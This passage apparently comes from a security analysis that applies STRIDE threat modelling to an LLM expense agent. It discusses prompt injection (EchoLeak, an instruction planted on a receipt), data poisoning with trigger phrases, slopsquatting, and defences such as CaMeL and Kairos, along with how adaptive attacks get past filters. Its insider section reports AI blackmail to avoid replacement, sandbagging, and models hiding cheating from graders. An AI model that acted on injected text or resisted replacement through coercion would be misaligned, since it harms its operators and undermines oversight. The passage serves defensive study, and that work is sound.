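Now suppose the company adds a second model that reviews payments at the end of each month. The agent attaches a note to one payment: "Exception agreed, no further review needed." The note fairly describes the manager's decision about that claim, but the reviewing model treats it as an instruction and skips all the employee's other claims too. The agent has gained some control over its own audit, so elevation of privilege is a reasonable label even though nobody sought the privilege. The usual remedy also helps, since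 the company can set the scope of the review in ordinary software. Plain factual mistakes can spread between models as well, and STRIDE has no good label for this. Nguyen and colleagues describe one agent extracting the wrong user's ID and the next agent using it to look up the wrong accounts.

When a person believes the output, the chart prompts a modeller to consider whether someone might impersonate the manager, or whether the manager might deny an approval, but not whether the genuine agent might mislead the manager. For example, a manager might approve a two-week hotel stay because the agent's summary says it was for a conference but omits that the conference lasted three days. Kohnfelder and Garg's indirect tampering, where someone causes a trusted party to change data improperly, would cover an employee who engineered the omission, but it poorly describes an agent that summarised badly.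 Nguyen and colleagues add that approval by a person may fail because the screen can hide what an action involves, or because people who face too many requests start approving them without reading.

The last route affects people who do not appear on the diagram. Suppose the agent wrongly tells the manager that a restaurant issues fake receipts, the manager warns other companies, and the restaurant loses business. All six properties of the expense system are intact. The case falls outside even the 1999 definition of a threat, which concerns undesirable effects on the system's own resources, because the restaurant's reputation is not one of those resources.

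### Invented package names

Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

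An early test showed that people would download packages whose names a model had invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 coding questions to several models and noted which invented names recurred. One was "huggingface-cli", where the correct form is "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

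The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), in which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Half their prompts came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the installation commands in the answers, asked each model which packages its code needed, and compared all the names with the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

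An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. So an attacker can find useful outputs by prompting the model, even though nobody can list everything it might say.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models in the earlier study, and 104 of the invented names were common to all five. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. Small models do worse. In *Evaluating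 Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Letting them retrieve relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%.

Attackers do not seem to have made much use of invented package names so far. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 such names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders, who also reserve names, may have registered some of the others.

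STRIDE handles this case fairly well. The attacker's code runs with the programmer's rights, which is elevation of privilege, and a modeller who looks at the flow from the registry to the programmer's computer should already be worried about malicious packages. Spoofing is a less natural label because there is no genuine package to impersonate. Manadhata and Wing's model fits too. The attacker reads the AI model's output at an exit point, publishes a package, and reaches the programmer's computer through an entry point. The AI model makes the mistake without an attacker's help, but the programmer usually just gets an error message until someone registers the package name.

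### The Meta leak

In 2026, a Meta employee exposed internal data by following an AI agent's advice. The agent's output led to harm because the employee believed it.

Information disclosure correctly describes the result, and a STRIDE analysis of the data would have covered how it could leak. But it probably would not have led anyone to examine the agent's advice. The usual defences, encryption and access checks, give limited protection when someone who already has access does the wrong thing in good faith. Kohnfelder and Garg had the same difficulty with well-meaning administrators, and recommended company policies as well as software. One of the six properties clearly failed in the Meta case, so it is poor evidence that STRIDE lacks a category, and better evidence that a team can have the right category and still look for the cause in the wrong place.

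### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of the pages had a police tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) includes the text of the tip. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic says the model was producing example content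 and was not trying to mislead anyone.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police found no sign of a breach. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

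Most of STRIDE doesn't apply. The form was open to the public, so the model gained no privilege. It didn't alter any existing record or read anything secret, and one tip doesn't overload a website. Anthropic could later trace the submission, so repudiation isn't the problem either.

Spoofing is harder to dismiss, because the system posed as a human witness. The police objected to it "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge". But the standard defence against spoofing is to verify people's identity, and a tip line that did this would lose witnesses who are afraid to give their names. Identity checks also would not deal with the main fault, which is that the tip was untrue. A person who sent the same words under a real name would have passed the checks and still misled the police.

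### Does STRIDE miss harmful outputs?

The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. STRIDE is a list of violations of six properties.
2. Some harmful outputs violate none of the six.
3. So STRIDE misses some harmful outputs.

The first premise is true of STRIDE as Microsoft came to teach it. The argument depends most on the second. A defender of STRIDE can dispute it by stretching integrity to mean correctness, which would cover both the misread receipt and the false tip, but categories are useful because they point to defences, and the defences for integrity do nothing about data that were wrong from the start. The restaurant is a clearer example, because none of the six properties of an expense system can be read to include a third party's reputation. The assumption that every harm violates one of the six properties is therefore false for a system like the expense agent,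 although it holds for most harm that an attacker causes through the same outputs.

STRIDE contains no prompt for these harms, but a team using it may still think of them, especially if it takes the question "What can go wrong?" seriously. The test of shopping agents by Aviv and colleagues is consistent with the argument but is far too small to settle it.

#### Adding a property

One response is to add a seventh property to STRIDE, such as safety, with "harmful output" as the matching threat. This would take little extra work. If the team applies it only to the agent that produces the model's text and the two flows that carry the text out, the expense diagram goes from 46 threats to 49. The addition would also make someone ask who might be hurt by a false summary, which may be most of the benefit.

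However, "safety" is much vaguer than the other six properties. A team can test whether a login works, but whether a sentence is safe depends on who reads it and what they do next. The new category also has no standard defences or threat tree. One added property is probably not enough either. Paying $4,800 for a $48.00 meal endangers nobody, so covering that mistake would require another property, such as correctness. A summary that treats some employees' claims more harshly than others would require fairness. Each added property covers more failures, but it also makes the list less useful as a guide to what to do.

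#### Listing the places where outputs take effect

The other reply is to list the exit points, since nobody can list the outputs. The agent has only two. At each one, the team considers the worst that any text could do and limits it. Besides limiting large sums and bank accounts, the payment service could reject any order whose amount differs from the one the employee typed on the claim form. That check would catch the misread receipt even if nobody had predicted it. This reply is stronger because the many possible texts can have only a few effects.

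Checking a model's outputs works best where someone can list the valid ones. *PackMonitor* (2026), for example, monitors a model as it generates code and aims to eliminate invented package names entirely. But a valid output can still be a bad one. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already exist on PyPI, as low-quality packages squatting on a name or as lookalikes. A check that the package exists would approve them all. Similarly, the payment service would accept a small claim for a family dinner that the agent had mistaken for a client dinner.

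The list of exit points can also become too long to be useful. A model that browses the web can send text to any form on any site, and a list of forbidden actions can easily omit one that matters, as Anthropic's instructions for the July test did. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, this removed the exit points, but it also rules out any test that needs the live web.

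Neither reply does much about the text that goes to the manager. The company should show the original receipt next to the summary, but this check depends on the manager being willing to read the receipt. The company can't limit what the manager will believe or whom they will tell.

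## The model as target and as tool user

An attacker can try to make the expense agent pay a false claim just by writing to it, without breaking into anything, because the agent reads whatever employees send. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the model's user and types the text in, for example in the note on an expense claim. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and needs no access to the model. A hotel could print such text on its invoice, and the employee who submits the invoice might not know about it.

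### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

The name comes from SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites. Many sites insert what a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command first and leave a blank for the visitor's text. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command.

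In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned engineers not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that databases process instructions and data differently, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article's example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to give such instructions less weight, but the model still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

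In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) put prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and buffer overflows, because in each case one channel carries both commands and data. They note that SQL injection declined because programmers changed the structure of queries, not because anyone got better at recognising malicious ones. But they agree with David C that no such fix exists inside a model, since ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from content. The two sources disagree mostly about whether the analogy helps engineers or misleads them, but both recommend using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do.

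The assumption that a system can tell instructions from data therefore doesn't hold for the model itself, though training makes attacks less likely to work. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's tests of coding agents running Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but an employee who files a claim every week can make many attempts.

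### Data poisoning

An attacker can also tamper with a model before deployment. Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to the text that a model learns from, much of which developers collect from the public web. A poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary testing can easily miss the problem.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models impractical to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger models were generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which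 gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

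These results don't show that anyone could poison a commercial product with 250 web pages. The largest model in the study was small by commercial standards, and writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, approving a false claim. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the poison survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

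STRIDE can classify data poisoning as tampering with a data store, but the training data is missing from the expense agent's diagram. The company rents its model from a developer and has never seen the data it was trained on, and the usual defences against tampering don't work on the public web, where anyone may publish. The diagram becomes more useful if the company fine-tunes the model on its own old claims. The modeller should then add the archive of claims as a data store, with an arrow to the model, and would see that employees wrote everything in it.

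### The confused deputy

One part of the prompt injection problem is the confused deputy problem, which computer scientists named long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority for them when they lack that authority themselves. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept statistics about its own use. The company let it write to any file in the compiler's home directory so that it could save those statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

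The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics. One user named the billing file as the place for the compiler to write debugging information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging file was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the company gave the compiler extra permission for a different purpose. The compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to update the check for every new one.

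His solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user would supply a token for the debugging file. A user with no right to change the bills would have no token for them, so the compiler could not overwrite them on that user's behalf.

### An instruction on a receipt

The company gives the expense agent authority to order payments, and employees give it claims to process. An employee could submit a $3,000 receipt for a family holiday with the tiny print claiming a manager's approval, and the model could act on that claim.

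| Step | Who or what does it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the receipt | Employee | Any employee may submit a claim |
| Put its text into the context window | Agent's software | The agent may read the inbox |
| Order the payment | Agent | The agent may order payments |
| Check the agent's credential and pay | Payment service | It pays any order in the right form from the agent |
| Record the payment | Payment service | It may write to the ledger |

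Every step passes the software's authorisation checks. The employee has broken company policy by lying, and the agent has broken the rule that large claims need a manager's approval. But that rule exists only as text in the context window, alongside the text that contradicts it. The payment service checks who sent the order but receives no information about whose wishes it reflects.

Hardy's solution would help here. When an employee submits a claim, the company's software could create a token allowing one payment to that employee's salary account, up to the amount on the claim form. For a claim above $200, the token would work only after the manager had signed it. The payment service would refuse any order without a valid token, and text on a receipt could not produce the manager's signature. For smaller claims, the token would work immediately, so the agent's judgement would be the only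 remaining check, and an employee could still try to influence it. David C similarly distinguishes an ordinary confused deputy, which a programmer can repair, from a language model, which is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the designer has to limit the damage its confusion can do.

#### Placing the payment in STRIDE

Three of the six STRIDE categories fit the holiday claim, and they point to different defences.

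| Category | Why an analyst might choose it | Usual defence | Does it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The line on the receipt poses as a manager's decision | Verify who sent the approval | Yes, if the payment service does the checking |
| Tampering | The employee causes a trusted agent to put a false entry in the ledger | Signatures and access checks on the data | No, because the employee may submit receipts and nobody altered this one |
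| Elevation of privilege | Someone who may only submit claims has in effect ordered a payment | Give the agent fewer rights | Yes, if the agent cannot order large payments alone |

A careful team would record all three, because a team that recorded only tampering might sign every receipt and still pay for the holiday. Elevation of privilege is the best single label because it describes what the employee gained, and it still applies if the injected text doesn't impersonate anyone.

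The diagram also affects whether a team finds the problem. Because the receipt inbox is a data store, the STRIDE chart does not prompt anyone to consider elevation of privilege there. That omission makes sense if stored text stays passive until a program uses it in a predictable way, but a receipt that the model obeys behaves more like a program. The assumption that each element has one role therefore fails for the inbox as well as for the agent.

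### EchoLeak

The best-known real case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), researchers at Aim Security showed in January 2025 that an outsider could steal confidential information by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't need to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's hidden instructions and include private information in a request to an outside server.

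Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. The company knew of no attacker who had used the flaw to steal customer data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Copilot was a confused deputy too. It had permission to read the employee's files, while the outsider could only send email. Experts have labelled the flaw in several ways. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, is titled "Information Disclosure" and lists the weakness type as injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the type was command injection in August 2025. Reddy and Gujral call it privilege escalation,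 another name for elevation of privilege. All of these labels are reasonable, since disclosure describes the result, injection the technique and escalation what the attacker gained.

### The case for drawing data flows

EchoLeak arguably supports the old method. A data-flow diagram of Copilot would show outsiders' text and private data entering the same process, and information leaving it. Any system where those three flows meet can leak, whatever the attacker writes, so a modeller doesn't need to predict the wording of the email or understand how the model works. The expense agent has the same three flows. Employees' text and confidential receipts enter it, and summaries and payment orders leave it.

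*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing security around it. It analyses eleven real attacks on AI agents using established principles, including least privilege (giving each part only the permissions it needs), complete mediation (checking every request) and secure information flow (keeping sensitive data from reaching places it should not go). All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, which is the kind of problem a data-flow diagram is good at showing. The researchers chose the cases and analysed them afterwards, so this doesn't prove that a team would have foreseen them.

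Treating the model as untrusted also suggests a better way to draw the expense agent. The modeller can split the agent's circle into the model and the software around it, with a trust boundary between them, so that everything the model outputs crosses a boundary before it has any effect. The modeller should still draw the model as a process. Drawing it as an external entity would express the distrust well, but the chart lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so the team would not be prompted to consider other threats.

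A diagram cannot make up for weak defences. Copilot had a filter for injected text, a rule that removed links to outside sites and a limit on which sites it could contact, and the researchers got past all three. Microsoft had evidently noticed that outside text could be dangerous and that answers could carry data out, so the more serious failure was probably in its answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?"

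A team can also leave a data flow off the diagram. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. A diagram of the company's systems would probably have left out that flow.

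### Separating control from data

If a model cannot keep instructions and data apart, the software around it can at least decide which text may influence which actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

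- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and can return only something simple, such as yes or no.
- Dual LLM: one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
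- Code then execute: the model writes a program for the task, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted data.
- Context minimisation: the software removes the user's request from the context window before the model writes its answer.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the fifth design. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

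For the expense agent, the plan could look like this:

```
claim   = inbox.read(claim_id)
account = payroll.salary_account(claim.logged_in_employee)
total   = reader_model("What is the total?", claim.receipt)
valid   = reader_model("Is this a business expense?", claim.receipt)

if valid and total <= 200:
    payments.send(account, total)
else:
    manager.ask(claim.receipt, total)
```

The software accepts only a number for the total and only yes or no for the second answer. The line about the manager's approval now has no effect, because no step in the plan checks the receipt for an approval. The $3,000 holiday goes to the manager with the original receipt attached. The misread $48.00 receipt would too, because the limit applies regardless of why the number is large.

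An injection can still make the second model classify a $150 family dinner as a business expense. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar risk in an agent that collects invoices. A malicious file can make the model treat it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by submitting a real invoice. Similarly, an employee who uses an injection to make the expense agent pay for one small dinner gains little more than an employee who submits a convincing fake receipt, a kind of fraud the company already had to deal with.

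### Filters

The main alternative is a filter, usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and tries to recognise injected instructions. Filters are easy to add because they don't require changing the agent. They often do well against a fixed list of attacks but do much worse when attackers can see the results and try again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time against the filters Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the PIGuard filter with an attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard had blocked every attack on the fixed list, but it let through 28.0% of the adaptive attacks.

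A check on the model's output can be much stronger if its designers know exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. But the operator probably knew the secrets in advance, which would have made them fairly easy to check for. The expense agent has no comparable list of sentences that it must never write to a manager.

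### What the defences cost

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated tasks, such as paying bills, and 629 attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within their threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text.

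Researchers who reran CaMeL reproduced its security results but not its task completion rate. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports no successful attacks, with about 30% of tasks completed. The choice of model may explain part of the drop in task completion, since CaMeL's developers got their figures with o3, a strong reasoning model, and *AgentSys* used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

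AgentDojo is also unusually easy for designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change and included helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent that ignores every instruction in outside text cannot finish them.

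*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on both sets of tasks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The AgentDyn figures for every defence except Kairos come from Li and colleagues.

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
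| Marking outside text as data | 49.2% | 81.7% | 27.6% | 55.0% |
| Filter | 9.5% | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo and GPT-4o for AgentDyn. Both are well behind current models, so the differences between defences are more informative than the exact rates. CaMeL was perfectly secure on AgentDyn because it did nothing. The filter also stopped nearly all work, since it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

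A simpler restriction, letting a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, shows the same pattern. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published logs and found that this restriction cut the attack success rate to 6.5%, while the agent still completed 69.7% of tasks. A filter recorded in the same logs allowed 7.9% of attacks and completed only 42.1% of tasks. But on AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent with tools chosen in advance completed only 8.3% of tasks, because the selection often excluded tools the agent later needed.

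Progent and Kairos are designed to be more flexible. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task and can update. Kairos applies a fixed policy to everything that leaves the agent's environment. It releases an action at once if the details, such as the recipient, come from a source the operator trusts. It holds doubtful actions while the agent continues working, and a second model or a person later decides whether to release them. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every doubtful action instead, it was about equally secure but completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo tasks. Much of Kairos's usefulness therefore depends on a second model that also reads untrusted text.

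There is some evidence that these defences withstand adaptive attacks better than filters do. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, on a small model. Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker against five defences that had stopped almost all the fixed attacks, and it weakened all of them except Progent. Adaptive attacks on Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent.

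Most of the attacks that still got past Kairos involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked far more often when users let the document determine the action. The expense agent is safer because the company can specify the possible actions in advance and have the agent take only a few details from the receipt. An assistant that handles whatever arrives in an inbox cannot work that way. Software outside the model can restore much of the separation between instructions and data, but this severely limits the agent when useful work depends on following instructions that nobody wrote down beforehand.

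These defences, like limits on the agent's exit points, do little to prevent misleading summaries. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that an agent's text causes by itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to the user's boss. Fixing the plan in advance prevents an injection in the calendar from changing the recipient, but the injection can still change all of the email's content.

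## Attacker profiles and the model as insider

Security teams often try to describe who might write a prompt injection. An attacker profile records a possible attacker's access, skill, resources, motive and tolerance of getting caught. Teams use it to decide which threats to consider. For example, a team could rule out an attack that needs a million dollars of equipment if the profile describes a bored teenager, but not if it describes a foreign intelligence service.

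The STRIDE chart lists 46 threats to the expense agent but not who would carry them out, so an attacker profile can help the company choose among them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter profile with three fields: means, motive and opportunity. The paper is for AI companies that must report the risks of using their own models internally, and it applies the profile to models as well as employees.

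A team that uses attacker profiles assumes that harm comes from an adversary it can describe. The expense agent's model is a hard case because it can cause a loss without an adversary.

### Who counts as an insider

The model already has authorised access, so the natural attacker profile to try is the insider. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation (*Understanding Insider Risk*, 2022). This widely used definition covers a bookkeeper who mistypes a payment as well as one who steals.

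The misread $48.00 receipt fits this definition except that CERT's wording refers to "an individual". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in US government policy. Official definitions do not require malice, but most refer to a person or personnel, so existing insider programmes may not cover models. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) bases its definition on betrayed trust, where an organisation gives someone access and that person uses it, or plans to, in a way that could do damage. Martin and Mercer argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person".

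Delaney and colleagues exclude mistakes that a model makes because a task is too hard for it, and they reserve the term "insider threats" for people, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they quote, counts sabotage by a model as an insider threat. The misread receipt, which costs the company $4,752, is therefore an insider threat under a slightly amended CERT definition but an ordinary bug under Delaney and colleagues' scheme.

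### Two profiles for the expense system

For comparison, imagine a dishonest salesperson who submits a claim every week.

| Field | Dishonest employee | The agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can submit claims and see their own receipts | Can read every claim, write to the manager and order payments |
| Skill | Can edit a photo of a receipt, and might copy an injection from the internet | Tests can measure it, but it changes with each release |
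| Resources | A laptop and a few spare hours | As much computing as the company pays for, at any hour |
| Motive | Money | None, a tendency from training, or an aim in the text it last read |
| Tolerance of getting caught | Low, because the employee could lose the job | No clear meaning |

The company can use the employee's profile to judge which attacks are likely. Someone who wants money and fears dismissal is more likely to inflate claims below the $200 limit at which the manager gets involved than to forge a receipt for $50,000. An attack on the payment service's code is also unlikely. The company can therefore check a random sample of small claims and tell employees that it does so.

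#### Access

A company can profile a model's access in almost the same way as a person's, by listing what each account can read and do. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems usually have access to far more information than a person in the same job, because organisations deploy them to process it in bulk. Access also tends to grow over time. An employee who changes jobs may keep the old permissions, and a manager may give an AI system new ones after reading its claim that it can't finish a task without them.

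A list of separate permissions can understate what they allow together. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of authorised actions whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. For example, if the expense agent may pay up to $200 without asking, fifteen payments of $200 would settle a $3,000 claim that the manager never saw. The access field should therefore include totals as well as single actions.

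#### Skill and resources

A company can test a model's skill more thoroughly than an employee's. Martin and Mercer note that models are "endlessly patient" and that automated tests run very quickly. No bookkeeper would tolerate being tested on 10,000 old receipts, but the company could give them to the model and count the errors.

The results go out of date, however. A salesperson's ability to forge receipts changes slowly, but the company that rents the expense agent's model could get a much more capable one overnight. Delaney and colleagues warn that a safety argument based on a model's lack of skill is the kind most likely to weaken over time, and recommend a new assessment when a more capable model comes into use. They also mention sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test to appear less capable than it is.

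A model's skill is harder to separate from its resources than a person's is. More computing time can let a model solve harder problems, so a test that strictly limits that time may underestimate what the deployed agent can do.

#### Motive

The motive field has at least three possible answers for a model. It may be empty, as with the misread receipt, where looking for a motive for the overpayment would not help prevent the next error.

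Training can also produce something that resembles a motive. Suppose the developer rewarded the model during training for every claim it closed. Approving a doubtful claim closes it sooner than asking the manager, so training could make approval more likely without anyone intending it. A team could measure this tendency without deciding whether the model wants anything.

Finally, the motive may come from whatever the model last read. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a checklist of threats for software that uses language models, gives an example. An employee's expense note tells a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve claims that broke the rules than to argue with loyal staff. Shostack expects that, without other controls, the agent would approve a stay at the Ritz. The next receipt might contain a different story, so the profile's motive field could change several times in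 an afternoon.

Martin and Mercer's own profile has separate fields for how deliberate an insider's actions are and how far an outsider directs them. It can therefore cover prompt injection, which resembles an outsider recruiting an employee. Martin and Mercer accept that intention is harder to define for a model, where it might mean the system's design, its instructions or behaviour that nobody planned.

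#### Tolerance of getting caught

When the attacker is a person, this field helps a company judge whether deterrence might work. The salesperson may stop after hearing that the company checks small claims, but it is unclear what would deter a model. Martin and Mercer apply deterrence to AI insiders by directing it at the outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI system, not at the system itself. They add that nobody has settled whether an AI system can be accountable for its actions, or who should be if it can't.

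Dismissal is also less effective against a model than against an employee. The company can stop one copy of the model, but any other copies have the same weights (trained parameters) and so probably the same fault.

Penalties during training are the nearest equivalent to deterrence. They can change a model's behaviour, but they depend on someone noticing what it did. In its report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes models that sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, though it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A penalty that applies only when the grader notices could teach a model to cheat less, to conceal more, or both.

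### Harm with no attacker present

The best-known evidence that a model can act against its operator without an attacker comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment". A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developer or operator did not intend. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces.

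In the main experiment, the model had access to a fictional company's internal emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. No attacker was trying to take control of the model. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model only two real options, accepting replacement or using the affair to attempt blackmail, and recorded which it chose.

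| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

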